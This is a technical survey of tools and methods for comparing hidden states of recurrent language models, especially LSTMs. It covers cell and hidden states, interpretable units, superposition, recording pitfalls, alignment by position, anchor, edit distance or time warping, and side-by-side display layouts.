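# Tools for comparing hidden states across input sequences in recurrent language models

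## What a recurrent language model stores and what the tools show

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads text one token (a character, a word or a piece of a word) at a time and, after each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The network keeps a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it with every token it reads. To study what such a network has learned about text, researchers often start by recording its hidden state as it reads two or more texts. They then line the texts up and look for places where the numbers agree or diverge.

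Most of the interactive tools for comparing hidden states date from 2015 to 2021 and were designed for one kind of recurrent network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Transformers have since displaced LSTMs in most language work. They access earlier tokens directly, so they don't need to compress them into one running state. But the problem of comparing hidden states remains, because newer recurrent designs such as the state-space model Mamba also carry a state from token to token.

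### Predicting the next token

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, the paper behind one of the best-known of these tools, write the computation in two lines. The network turns the word $w_t$ into a vector $x_t$ and combines it with the previous state:

$$h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

$$p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

The model applies the same learned function, RNN, at every step, and the hidden state $h_t$ always has the same number of coordinates, however long the text. The expression $W h_t + b$ gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to one. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next.

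In these formulas, only the state carries information from earlier inputs. If a network reliably predicts a closing quotation mark 200 characters after the opening one, its state just before the closing mark must differ from the state it would have had without the opening mark. This is the whole reason for examining the state, but it doesn't establish where in the vector the difference is or whether a person could recognise it.

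In the simplest recurrent network the function is

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh} h_{t-1} + W_{hx} x_t + b_h)$$

where tanh squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. The matrix $W_{hh}$ can mix every coordinate of the old state into every coordinate of the new one, at every token. Such networks are also hard to train on long texts, because the error signal shrinks as it passes back through many steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 to deal with that problem, and their remedy happens to make the state easier to inspect.

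### The LSTM's two vectors

An LSTM carries a second vector beside $h$, the cell state $c$. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, give the standard equations as follows, with σ for the logistic function, which returns a number between 0 and 1, and ∘ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_{ch} h_{t-1} + W_{cx} x_t + b_c)$$

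$$i_t = \sigma(W_{ih} h_{t-1} + W_{ix} x_t + b_i)$$

$$f_t = \sigma(W_{fh} h_{t-1} + W_{fx} x_t + b_f)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_{oh} h_{t-1} + W_{ox} x_t + b_o)$$

$$c_t = i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t + f_t \circ c_{t-1}$$

$$h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The vector $\tilde{c}_t$ is candidate content that the network could add to the cell state at this token. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state the network keeps, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate it adds. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state appears in $h_t$, without changing the cell state itself. The network uses $h_t$ to make its prediction and compute the next set of gates.

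If one coordinate of $c$ holds 0.8, a forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0 (real gates only approach these values) keep it at 0.8 whatever the next token is. A forget gate of 0, an input gate of 1 and a candidate of −0.6 change it to −0.6. With both gates at 1 and a candidate close to 1, it rises to about 1.8, and a coordinate that does this repeatedly is a counter. A coordinate of $c$ can therefore grow with the length of the text, while a coordinate of $h$ always stays between −1 and 1.

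If the output gate for a coordinate is near 0, that coordinate of $h$ is near 0 as well, even though the cell may still hold its 0.8. Someone who recorded only $h$ would see the information disappear and then return a few words later. Strobelt and colleagues built their tool to accept either vector and found the cell states easier to work with.

### Units, activations and features

A unit is one coordinate of a state vector, and its activation is its value at one token. Some papers call a unit a cell or a neuron, and Strobelt and colleagues call it "a hidden state".

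A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as nesting depth or whether the subject is plural. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". The second, any property that people can understand, is too narrow because a network might represent something real that nobody has a name for yet. They tentatively settle on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Comparing texts tends to limit users to the second definition, because they cannot write two sentences that differ only in some property unless they have already thought of that property.

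### Why one unit at a time

The elementwise products are what make it reasonable to follow a single unit. For unit $k$ the cell update reads

$$c_{t,k} = f_{t,k}\, c_{t-1,k} + i_{t,k}\, \tilde{c}_{t,k}$$

and no other unit's cell value appears in it. Levy and colleagues unroll this rule back to the start of the text. Each unit turns out to hold a weighted sum of all its past candidates, where the weight on an old candidate is its input gate at the time multiplied by every forget gate since. Each unit has its own set of weights, so one can retain a word from forty tokens back while its neighbour has already dropped it.

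Units still influence one another, since the gates and the candidate depend on the whole of $h_{t-1}$. Levy and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing parts of the LSTM. In a medium-sized word-level model, perplexity (which is lower when a model predicts better) was 83.9 for the full LSTM and 140.9 without the gates. When they removed $h_{t-1}$ from both the candidate and the gates, so that no unit in a layer depended on any other unit's past, perplexity was 83.3. This is evidence that the separate running sums can account for most of the LSTM's performance. However, any one of these sums may still mean nothing to a human reader, and a standard LSTM still has the cross-connections.

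Elhage and colleagues offer a more general test of whether single coordinates deserve attention. If a word embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix and the weights that read it undo the multiplication, the model behaves exactly as before with completely different coordinates, so none of the original coordinates was special. They call a basis privileged when something in the architecture, typically a function applied to each coordinate separately, breaks this symmetry. An LSTM's cell state has a privileged basis because the gates would multiply the wrong numbers after a general rotation of $c$. Reordering the units, or flipping the sign of one and correcting the weights around it, still gives the same model. The order of units in a picture and the sign a unit takes for singular subjects therefore have no meaning.

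### Why one unit may not be enough

A privileged basis makes it possible for features to line up with units. It does not force them to. If features correspond to directions in the state, then the state at any token is roughly a sum,

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \ldots$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and the vector $W_i$ is its direction. A localised code is the special case in which $W_i$ has a single non-zero coordinate. In a distributed code, many coordinates of $W_i$ are non-zero. There is a wide range in between: *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) counts as distributed a feature on two to five neurons as well as one on 10 to 20 percent of a layer, or on all of it.

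One reason networks use distributed codes is that they have more features to represent than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave one dimension each to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this use of fewer dimensions than features superposition, and it makes individual units respond to unrelated features.

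Recurrence seems likely to make this crowding worse than it was in those networks, which were not recurrent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) surveys the subject and analyzes a task in which a recurrent network must reproduce its inputs after a delay. To retain $d$ features for $\tau$ steps, the network has to account for $d(\tau+1)$ combinations of feature and age. Fifty features and a delay of nineteen tokens already make 1,000 combinations, though a trained network may drop some of them.

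Trained LSTMs store some properties in single units and others across many units, and sometimes store the same property both ways. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reports a network with eight units, trained on strings that interleave six kinds of bracket, in which six of the units behaved as separate counters. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examines a word-level English LSTM with two layers of 650 units each. Where this network stored the subject's grammatical number depended on the sentences tested. To carry number to a distant verb, it relied mainly on two units, one for singular and one for plural. Setting the plural unit to zero cut accuracy from 92 percent to 48 percent on sentences where a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb. When the verb followed closely, no single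 unit was essential. A linear classifier could still read the subject's number from the rest of the network for a few words, until the next noun overwrote it.

### The table behind the pictures

Every tool draws its display from a table with one row for each token and one column for each unit. The example below shows made-up values for three units, A, B and C, over two short sentences.

| Position | Sentence 1 | A | B | C | Sentence 2 | A | B | C |
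|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | The | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | dog | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | dogs | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | by | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | by | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | the | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | the | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | gate | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | gate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 6 | barks | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | bark | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first row is identical in both halves because the network has read the same input so far. From the second row on, unit A has opposite signs in the two sentences, and this difference lasts through "gate", where the network uses its state to predict the verb. Unit B rises on nouns in both sentences. Unit C falls steadily, as it would if it tracked distance from the start.

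Unit A is the obvious candidate for tracking grammatical number, but two sentences are not enough to confirm this. It might instead respond to a final "s" or to the word "dogs". It might also be one of forty units that carry number together, with the other thirty-nine not shown in the table. A full table would be much wider, with 1,300 columns for the cell states alone in the network that Lakretz and colleagues studied.

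### Text coloured by one unit

The practice of reading such a table by eye took hold with Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They were not the first to study what character-level networks retain over long stretches, and they credit Hermans and Schrauwen, who had looked at how such networks close parentheses in 2013. Their own contribution was a picture that needs almost no explanation. They printed a passage of text and coloured each character by the value of one unit, using tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1. That is a single column of the table, laid over the text it came from. (A version of the paper from the workshop track of a 2016 conference explains why some later work gives it that date.)

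They trained on two contrasting texts, *War and Peace*, which is about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English, and about 6.2 million characters of source code from the Linux kernel, which is full of brackets and indentation. On each text they trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (a simplified relative of the LSTM with one state vector), with one to three layers and in several sizes. The single-layer LSTMs had 64 to 512 units, or roughly 50,000 to 1.3 million parameters, which is very small by present standards. The coloured passages come from the best LSTM on each text.

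One unit's value was high at the start of each line and fell with every character until the line break. Other units switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments and strings in the code, or inside the parentheses after an "if", and one unit's value rose as the code became more deeply indented. The network was trained only to predict the next character, without labels for any of these features. Tracking the position in the line helps with that task in *War and Peace*, where a line break comes about every 70 characters.

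The quotation unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. During training the error signal reached back only 100 characters, so the network could not have learned directly from an example that long. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit first developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. Other measurements are also consistent with long retention. Many forget gates spent most of their time above 0.9, and several of these hardly ever dropped below it. Karpathy and colleagues also compared the LSTM with a model that sees only the preceding 20 characters. The LSTM was only slightly better at predicting closing braces in the code when the opening brace was within 20 characters. Its advantage grew up to a distance of about 60 characters and then slowly declined.

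The paper reports "multiple interpretable cells" and shows several, but it does not give a total, describe the search, or say how many units were passed over. Karpathy's own rough figure for character-level networks of this sort, an impression rather than a measurement, was that about 5 percent of units were interpretable, or about 25 in a layer of 512. A large portion of the rest did nothing he could interpret. Because superposition can make single units hard to interpret, the low share does not prove that the remaining 95 percent are idle.

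### What a single coloured passage leaves open

The pictures work well as an existence proof. The quotation unit makes it hard to argue now, as one could before, that an LSTM might be able to track quotation marks in principle but never learn to do so from real text. The pictures are much weaker as a way of finding out what a given unit does.

In a novel, quoted text usually has more "I" and "you", more questions and more present tense than the narration. A unit that responded to conversational language would therefore colour many pages in nearly the same way as the quotation unit. Telling the two apart requires comparing the same words with and without quotation marks, and testing narration inside the marks. A passage that someone picked because it looked good provides neither test. Similarly, a unit with several unrelated meanings will seem to have only one if the passage contains only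 one of them. With hundreds of units to choose from, some will match almost any pattern over a single page.

The colours also show the activity of only one unit, so a reader can't tell from them whether twenty others carry the same information. Nor do they show whether the network uses that unit when it predicts the closing mark. Strobelt and colleagues describe these visualisations as static and set out to "extend beyond single examples" with an interactive tool that searches a large text for similar activity. Their approach, like most of the later work, compares several texts instead of examining one. The task is then to find the units whose activity is similar for inputs that share the feature and different for inputs that differ in it.

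## Recording the states and aligning the sequences

To compare hidden states across two texts, a user needs a file of recorded states and a rule for pairing states from one text with states from the other. Poor choices in recording or pairing can produce spurious differences or hide real ones.

### Which vector to record

At each token, an LSTM layer computes a cell state, a hidden state and three gates. A user can record any of these, or the change in a state since the previous token. The made-up values below are for one unit at each token before the verb in "The keys to the cabinets are". The unit stores a plural subject as 0.8, and its output gate opens just before the verb.

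| Token | Cell state c | Change in c | Output gate | Hidden state h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| keys | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| to | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| the | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| cabinets | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

The cell state shows how long the unit retains the information, and the change in the cell state shows at which word the unit stored it. The hidden state h shows when the unit passes the information to the rest of the network. Someone who recorded only h would probably conclude that the unit responds to "cabinets", which comes three tokens after the word at which the unit stored the information.

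LSTMVis, whose developers preferred cell states, can display the gates too. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, present a tool called RNNVis that works mainly with changes. Their justification starts from a network with a single state vector that begins at zero. The final state is then the sum of all the changes along the way, so the exponentiated score for output class $i$ splits into one factor per word:

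$$\exp(u_i^\top h_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp(u_i^\top \Delta h_t), \qquad \Delta h_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

Here $u_i$ holds the output weights for class $i$. For an LSTM, Ming and colleagues instead use the change in the cell state c, because they regard it as the long-term memory. This is sensible, but the product formula doesn't apply to c, because the output layer takes h as input, and h is computed from c through a tanh and the output gate. A large change in c therefore shows that a word altered the memory, but the word may not have affected the prediction yet.

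Changes in the hidden state are also a poor record of values that persist. If a unit stays at 0.8 for thirty tokens, its change is zero at the last twenty-nine.

Gates help explain a pattern already found in c, and they also carry some information of their own. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) measured this information by recording h, c and the three gates in both layers of the network that Lakretz and colleagues later examined. For each of the ten resulting sets of vectors, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the sentence's main verb was singular or plural, a task where chance accuracy is 50 percent. On sentences where the language model gave the correct verb form the higher probability, the second-layer probes averaged 91 percent on c, 90 percent on h and 86 or 87 percent on the gates. The first-layer probes reached 76 percent on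 c, 74 percent on h and 68 or 69 percent on the gates.

So for this feature, the choice of layer mattered a good deal, but the choice between c and h hardly did. But a probe uses all 650 units at once, so its accuracy doesn't measure how easy any single unit is to follow by eye. c may still be better for that.

### Which layer to record

Lakretz and colleagues found both of their long-distance number units in the second and last layer, which they say makes sense because number information has to reach the output layer to affect the verb. Ming and colleagues also display the last layer in their LSTM examples. This argument for using the last layer is weaker for a feature that the network uses only as an intermediate step, which could just as well be in an earlier layer. Recording every layer is safer if disk space allows.

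It is easy to record the wrong layer. Sebastian Gehrmann, one of the LSTMVis developers, wrote a script that trains a two-layer LSTM and exports its states for the viewer. By default, it saves only the first layer's cell states. The accompanying guide, *tensorflow statereader*, explains how to switch from cell states to hidden states by changing `s[0][0]` to `s[0][1]`. The first index, which selects the layer, stays at 0. The same setting would have missed both number units in the network that Lakretz and colleagues studied.

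Inconsistent numbering adds to the confusion. Giulianelli and colleagues count layers from 0, so their "layer 1" is the second layer, whereas layer numbers in the LSTMVis configuration file start at 1. Lakretz and colleagues number units continuously across layers, with 1 to 650 in the first layer and 651 to 1,300 in the second.

Some implementations save time by not exposing intermediate values, which makes those values difficult to record. NeuralHydrology, a library for hydrological models, includes *CustomLSTM*, a much slower LSTM that returns the states and activations that the library's fast version does not. Gehrmann's script replaces TensorFlow's built-in recurrent loop with an explicit one that stores the state at every step. The guide recommends this replacement only for analysis.

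### Where the state starts

A recurrent network needs some state before it reads the first token. Ming and colleagues always begin with a vector of zeros. This is simple and reproducible, but a network trained on continuous text rarely encounters an all-zero state. Jumelet (2020) notes that LSTM language models perform better when they first read a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker. Jumelet's *diagNNose*, a library for recording and analysing activations, lets users set the starting state from a sentence or a whole corpus. Two texts being compared must start from the same state. A careful user might also repeat the comparison with a few different openings, in case a unit's behaviour depends on them.

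Failing to reset the state between test sentences is a mistake. Gehrmann's script reads the corpus in chunks of 30 tokens and passes the final state of each chunk to the next, so the network processes the corpus as one continuous text. This is reasonable for a corpus search, where each sentence should be processed in its ordinary context, but wrong for comparing a pair of test sentences. If a file contains "The key to the cabinets is" followed by "The keys to the cabinets are", the network begins the second sentence with the first still in its state. The two rows for "The" will then differ, even though the sentences are identical up to that word.

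How long this contamination lasts depends on the forget gates, because the share of an old cell value that remains is the product of the forget gate values since then. With a forget gate of 0.9 at every token, 35 percent of the old value remains after ten tokens and 12 percent after twenty. With a gate of 0.99, 37 percent remains after a hundred. Old content also influences later gates through h, so no fixed number of tokens makes the comparison safe.

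The problem is easy to detect because two texts that begin with the same words should produce identical recorded states, apart from rounding, up to the first token that differs. If the states differ before that token, something other than the text has affected the recording. The same check can show that dropout, a training technique that sets random units to zero, was left on.

By default, Gehrmann's script divides the corpus into 20 streams and processes them in parallel. Judging from the code, it then flattens the result so that 20 consecutive rows come from 20 different places in the corpus. Pairing these rows with a list of words in reading order would put the wrong word beside almost every state. Swapping the stream and time axes before flattening restores the reading order within each stream. The script also appears to run the training step while recording, which changes the weights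 slightly as it goes. The states for two sentences far apart in the file would then come from slightly different networks.

### Separating the model from the viewer

In LSTMVis, the program that runs the network and the program that draws the pictures are completely separate. The user runs the network once, exports the states, and from then on the viewer reads only the files. The LSTMVis documentation asks for three of them:

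- an HDF5 file with the state vectors for every token (HDF5 is a binary format for large arrays of numbers);
- an HDF5 file with a number identifying the word at every token;
- a dictionary file that maps those numbers back to words.

A short configuration file in YAML, a plain-text format, names the project and describes the contents. For each recorded array, it lists the layer and whether the array holds cell states or outputs. The server searches its data directory for these files and loads the data they describe.

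Users can also supply annotations, such as part-of-speech tags or nesting depth. According to the LSTMVis instructions, an annotation file contains one value per token, which can be a category with its own dictionary or a number within a stated range. The viewer shows these values alongside the text. An annotation file that is misaligned with the states by even one row can create a false pattern or hide a real one, so it needs the same care as the word list.

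Strobelt and colleagues chose this separation so that the viewer would work with any deep-learning framework. They trained their own models in Torch, and later users could export from TensorFlow or Keras. The viewer accepts any vector that changes from token to token, even if it doesn't come from an LSTM. One researcher loaded a model with recurrent and convolutional layers, trained on DNA sequences, and noticed that one layer was using very few of its units. *Visual Analytics System for Hidden States in Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a similar separation, with scripts that write data files and a configuration file that gives their location.

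A viewer with no model, however, cannot process a new sentence. A user who sees an interesting unit and wants to try the same phrase in the plural has to go back to the model, record again and reload. RNNVis keeps the trained model attached, so users can type a sentence into the control panel and see the network's response.

### How much space the states take

For a network with 2 layers of 650 units, one million tokens of text and 4 bytes per number, the cell states alone take

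$$2 \times 650 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 4 = 5{,}200{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

or 5.2 GB. Adding the hidden state and the three gates brings this to 26 GB. Storing each number in 2 bytes would halve either figure, at some cost in precision. For comparison, the sample dataset of children's books that comes with LSTMVis is 2.2 GB.

One of the conversion tools supplied with LSTMVis replaces each unit with two, one holding the positive part of its activation and the other the size of the negative part. LSTMVis counts a unit as "on" when its activation is at or above a threshold, so without this split, a unit that encodes something as a strongly negative value would look inactive. With the split, cell states for the million tokens would need 10.4 GB. The files stay uncompressed so that the viewer can read any part of them quickly.

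These sizes matter only for searches through a large corpus. Recording the cell states for two six-word sentences takes about 62 kilobytes, and an experiment with four sets of 600 six-word sentences needs about 75 megabytes. Jumelet's library reduces memory use further by writing activations to disk during extraction, and it can extract activations for just the tokens a user selects.

### Writing the inputs

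The simplest input for a comparison is a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the property under study. "The key to the cabinets is" and "The keys to the cabinets are" nearly meet this definition for grammatical number. With only one pair, a researcher can't separate the effect of number from the effect of the particular word that carries it, or of that word's frequency in the training text.

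Templates reduce the effect of any single word by repeating the comparison with different words in the same structure. Lakretz and colleagues drew from pools of 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 15 verbs, 10 adverbs, 5 prepositions, 10 proper names and 10 locations. One of their templates produces sentences like "the boy near the car greets the guy". They generated 600 sentences for each condition and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the activation at each word. A unit that responded to plural subjects in general would stand out in these averages, whereas the other nouns would dilute the response of a unit that responded only to "keys".

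A good template also varies irrelevant features independently of the feature being studied. In the sentence about the boy and the car, either noun can be singular or plural, which gives four conditions. Suppose a unit tracks only the most recent noun, taking the value −0.6 if it is singular and 0.6 if it is plural. Comparing "the boy near the car" with "the boys near the cars" would show a difference of 1.2 just before the verb, as if the unit stored the number of the subject. When the second noun varies separately, averaging over it reduces the apparent effect of the subject to zero. The pair about keys and cabinets already partly avoids this error, because "cabinets" is plural in both sentences.

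Studies differ in how sensible their test sentences are. Lakretz and colleagues chose their words so that no combination would be semantically odd. Giulianelli and colleagues used an existing test set that contains 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, made by replacing the context words with random words of the same grammatical type. Nonsense prevents the network from guessing the verb form from the meaning, but it is also unlike anything in the training text. The language model chose the right form in 78.1 percent of the natural sentences and 70.7 percent of the nonsense ones. Some features of its state may therefore reflect difficulty with unfamiliar text, so it is worth checking that a pattern appears in both kinds of sentence.

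Researchers can also select natural sentences instead of writing new ones. Giulianelli and colleagues started with about 1.5 million annotated Wikipedia sentences and kept those that met fixed conditions, such as having exactly five words between subject and verb and a noun of the opposite grammatical number three words after the subject. This gives varied, realistic text with a common structure, but it requires a large annotated corpus and leaves the other words between subject and verb uncontrolled.

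Even in a large and varied set of sentences, two properties that tend to occur together can be hard to tell apart. The number of phrases still open at a given word, called its depth, usually rises with the word's position in the sentence, so a unit that only counts words can appear to track syntax. To separate depth from position, Lakretz and colleagues generated 300 sentences of each length from 2 to 25 words, then sampled evenly from all combinations of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8.

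### Aligning by position

An alignment is a list of pairs $(i, j)$. For each pair, the user compares the state after token $i$ of one text with the state after token $j$ of the other. The simplest rule pairs equal positions, so that $i = j$.

Aligning by position works for "The key to the cabinets is" and "The keys to the cabinets are" because both have six words, and each position has the same grammatical role in both. From the second word through "cabinets", any difference between the hidden states must come from the subject's number or from the words "key" and "keys" themselves. The difference at "cabinets" bears on the network's choice of verb. The inputs differ again at the sixth word, so a difference there mixes the effect of the subject with the effect of having just read "is" or "are". Lakretz and colleagues could average the network's activations by position because every sentence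 from a given template has the same layout.

Aligning the states by position fails for "The key is" and "The key near the old cabinets is". The table shows made-up values for two units. Unit N stores the subject's grammatical number until the verb, with negative values for singular. Unit P falls by 0.1 at every token.

| Position | Short sentence | N | P | Long sentence | N | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
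| 1 | The | 0.0 | 0.9 | The | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | key | −0.7 | 0.8 | key | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | is | −0.1 | 0.7 | near | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | | | | the | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | | | | old | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| 6 | | | | cabinets | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | | | | is | −0.1 | 0.3 |

At position 3, unit N differs by 0.6 between the sentences only because one sentence has reached its verb and the other hasn't. Both subjects are "key", but a user looking for number units might conclude that N distinguishes them. If both sentences continued with the same words, the error would continue at later positions, because each word of the short sentence comes four positions before its counterpart.

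### Aligning on a shared anchor

An anchor is a point that has the same role in both texts, such as the subject, the verb or a closing bracket. With the verb as the anchor, position 3 of the short sentence aligns with position 7 of the long one. Unit N then has the value −0.1 in both, so the false difference disappears.

Unit P now differs by 0.4, although it matched exactly when the user aligned by position. The difference is real, but it comes from the network having read four more tokens, not from grammatical number. Aligning by position holds the token count constant and aligning on the verb holds the grammatical role constant, but no alignment can do both when the sentences have different lengths before the verb. The user can avoid this problem by choosing sentences that match in both length and structure, such as "The key near the old cabinets is" and "The keys near the old cabinets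 are".

A second problem is that a network may store the same fact differently as time passes. Giulianelli and colleagues aligned their Wikipedia sentences with the subject at step 0, the intervening noun at step 3 and the verb at step 6, regardless of how many words came before the subject. They trained a separate probe on the cell state at each step and tested it on all the others. The probe trained at the subject did poorly on later steps, while probes trained between the subject and the verb worked well throughout that stretch, at least in sentences where the model predicted the verb correctly. In the example above, the token before the verb is the subject itself in the short sentence and a word four tokens after the subject in the long one. Although unit N is stable, other parts of the state may represent the same grammatical number differently at those two points.

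Ming and colleagues give an example of anchoring by eye. They compared the response of a small network, trained to classify restaurant reviews, at the word "though" in two sentences. One is "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful". The other swaps the two clauses, so the complaint about the staff comes first and "though" introduces the praise for the food. The word is fifth in the first sentence and sixth in the second. The display puts the sentences side by side, and the user finds the common word. This works for a pair of short sentences, but for hundreds of pairs someone has to mark the anchors in the data.

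### Matching with gaps

Edit distance finds an alignment automatically from the words. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ tokens of text $a$ and the first $j$ tokens of text $b$, then

$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 \\ D(i-1,j-1) + [a_i \neq b_j] \end{cases}$$

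where the bracket equals 1 if the tokens differ and 0 if they match. A program fills in the table from the beginning, starting with $D(i,0) = i$ and $D(0,j) = j$, and then traces back the choices that led to the final value. For "The key is" and "The key near the old cabinets is", the distance is 4. The program pairs "The" with "The", "key" with "key" and "is" with "is", and treats the four words in between as an insertion. The user compares states only at the three matched pairs.

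This rule suits texts that share most of their wording and differ by local changes. It uses only the text, so it can't bias the result towards similar states. But the same word can have different roles, particularly when a common word such as "the" occurs several times. Edit distance also preserves order, so it can't match a phrase that has moved as well as the words it moved past. For the two restaurant sentences, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the distance is 10. Three different alignments give this distance. One pairs the two occurrences of "though", another matches the whole clause about the staff and leaves "though" unmatched, and a third pairs the words by position, although none of those pairs are identical. Edit distance alone therefore can't select the alignment that Ming and colleagues wanted.

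### Warping the states

Dynamic time warping, which speech researchers adopted to match words spoken at different speeds, aligns the numbers instead of the words. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the state after token $i$ in one text and the state after token $j$ in the other. The program finds the path with the lowest total:

$$D(i,j) = d(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The path starts at the first pair of tokens, ends at the last pair and never goes backwards. One token may match several in the other text. For unit N in the table, warping pairs the short sentence's "key" with every token from "key" to "cabinets" in the other sentence, then pairs the two verbs, for a total difference of 0.2. The result looks excellent, since the program found the grammatical correspondence without being given any grammatical rules.

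Dynamic time warping finds the alignment by minimising the very difference the user wants to measure. Suppose a unit switches on at an opening quotation mark in one text and one token late in another. Its values over five tokens are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 in the first and 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 in the second. Aligned by position, the total difference is 2. Warping repeats zeros so that the ones line up, which reduces the total to 0. It also removes the delay, which might have been the most informative thing about the unit. When two texts have the same length, alignment by position is one of the possible warping paths, so warping never gives a larger total than alignment by position. Warping also makes unrelated texts look more alike.

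Using the warped states as evidence of similarity is therefore circular. This is less of a problem when the user computes the path from something else, such as part-of-speech tags, and then examines the states along it. Taking the path from one layer and the evidence from another helps only partly, because the second layer computes its states from the first. A user who warps the states under study can at least warp many unrelated pairs as well and check whether the pair of interest has an unusually low total distance.

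LSTMVis avoids the circularity differently. It uses states to find passages and ranks them by how many selected units they share, and the user then judges whether the words have something in common. The matches can have different lengths, and the tool shows each on its own row. Strobelt and colleagues' matching procedure uses neither edit distance nor warping, and RNNVis also leaves the user to pair words.

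### When the tokens are smaller than words

Aligning by position is much more fragile for character-level networks. In "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets", the extra "s" shifts every later character by one. At each of the sixteen remaining positions of the shorter text, the network has just read a different character in each text, so a unit that responds to spaces will appear to differ between singular and plural. Aligning the characters by edit distance fixes this with a single gap. States can also be compared only at the end of each word, for example after the following space. With either method, a unit that counts characters since the start of the line will still be one step ahead in the plural text.

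Subword tokens cause the same shift less predictably, because the number of pieces in a word depends on the tokenizer. Jumelet gives an example from RoBERTa, a Transformer model whose tokenizer keeps "confuse" whole but splits "confuses" into "conf" and "uses". He therefore restricts his tests to verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens, which is also the cleanest solution for comparing states. If a split word is unavoidable, the right state to use is the one after its last piece, when the network has read the whole word. The network has still made one more update than for the unsplit form, and that alone may change the state.

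Alignment also needs care when one text is run through two models. *LMDIFF* (Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) compares the probabilities that two Transformers assign to each token of the same text. It aligns the tokens by position and requires both models to have the same tokenizer and vocabulary, so that each position refers to the same token. A shared tokenizer would also let a user align the hidden states of two recurrent models by position, but if the models were trained separately, unit 17 in one would have no particular relation to unit 17 in the other.

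## Displaying two or more sequences side by side

Recording and alignment produce one table of numbers per text, often with hundreds of columns, and the user needs a picture that makes the tables easy to compare. Ming and colleagues took the layouts for RNNVis from a 2011 survey in which Michael Gleicher and others sorted designs for visual comparison into three kinds. Juxtaposition places the items next to each other. Superposition draws them in the same space. Explicit encoding computes a relationship between the items, such as their difference, and draws that.

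*Considerations for Visualizing Comparison* (Gleicher, 2018) illustrates three layouts with readings from two sensors. Juxtaposition shows two separate line charts, superposition shows both lines on one chart, and explicit encoding shows a single line for sensor X minus sensor Y. Juxtaposition is the most common choice. Of the 245 examples that *Comparative Layouts Revisited* (L'Yi, Jo and Seo, 2020) collected from 127 papers, 106 used juxtaposition, 39 superposition and 38 explicit encoding, while 55 mixed several layouts.

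### The three layouts applied to states

Juxtaposition shows each text's states in full. The texts can have different lengths, and a wrong alignment doesn't distort the values shown, because the display doesn't combine them. But the user has to do the comparing. To compare unit 312 at the word before the verb, the user has to find the right row and column in both pictures and remember one colour while looking at the other, so small differences are particularly easy to miss. L'Yi and colleagues cite a study in which people often picked the wrong cells when matching two heat maps placed side by side.

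L'Yi and colleagues distinguish placing whole charts side by side from placing matching items side by side. For hidden states, the second option means interleaving the rows, with unit 1 from the first text directly above unit 1 from the second, then unit 2 from each. This puts matching values next to each other but makes it harder to see either text as a whole.

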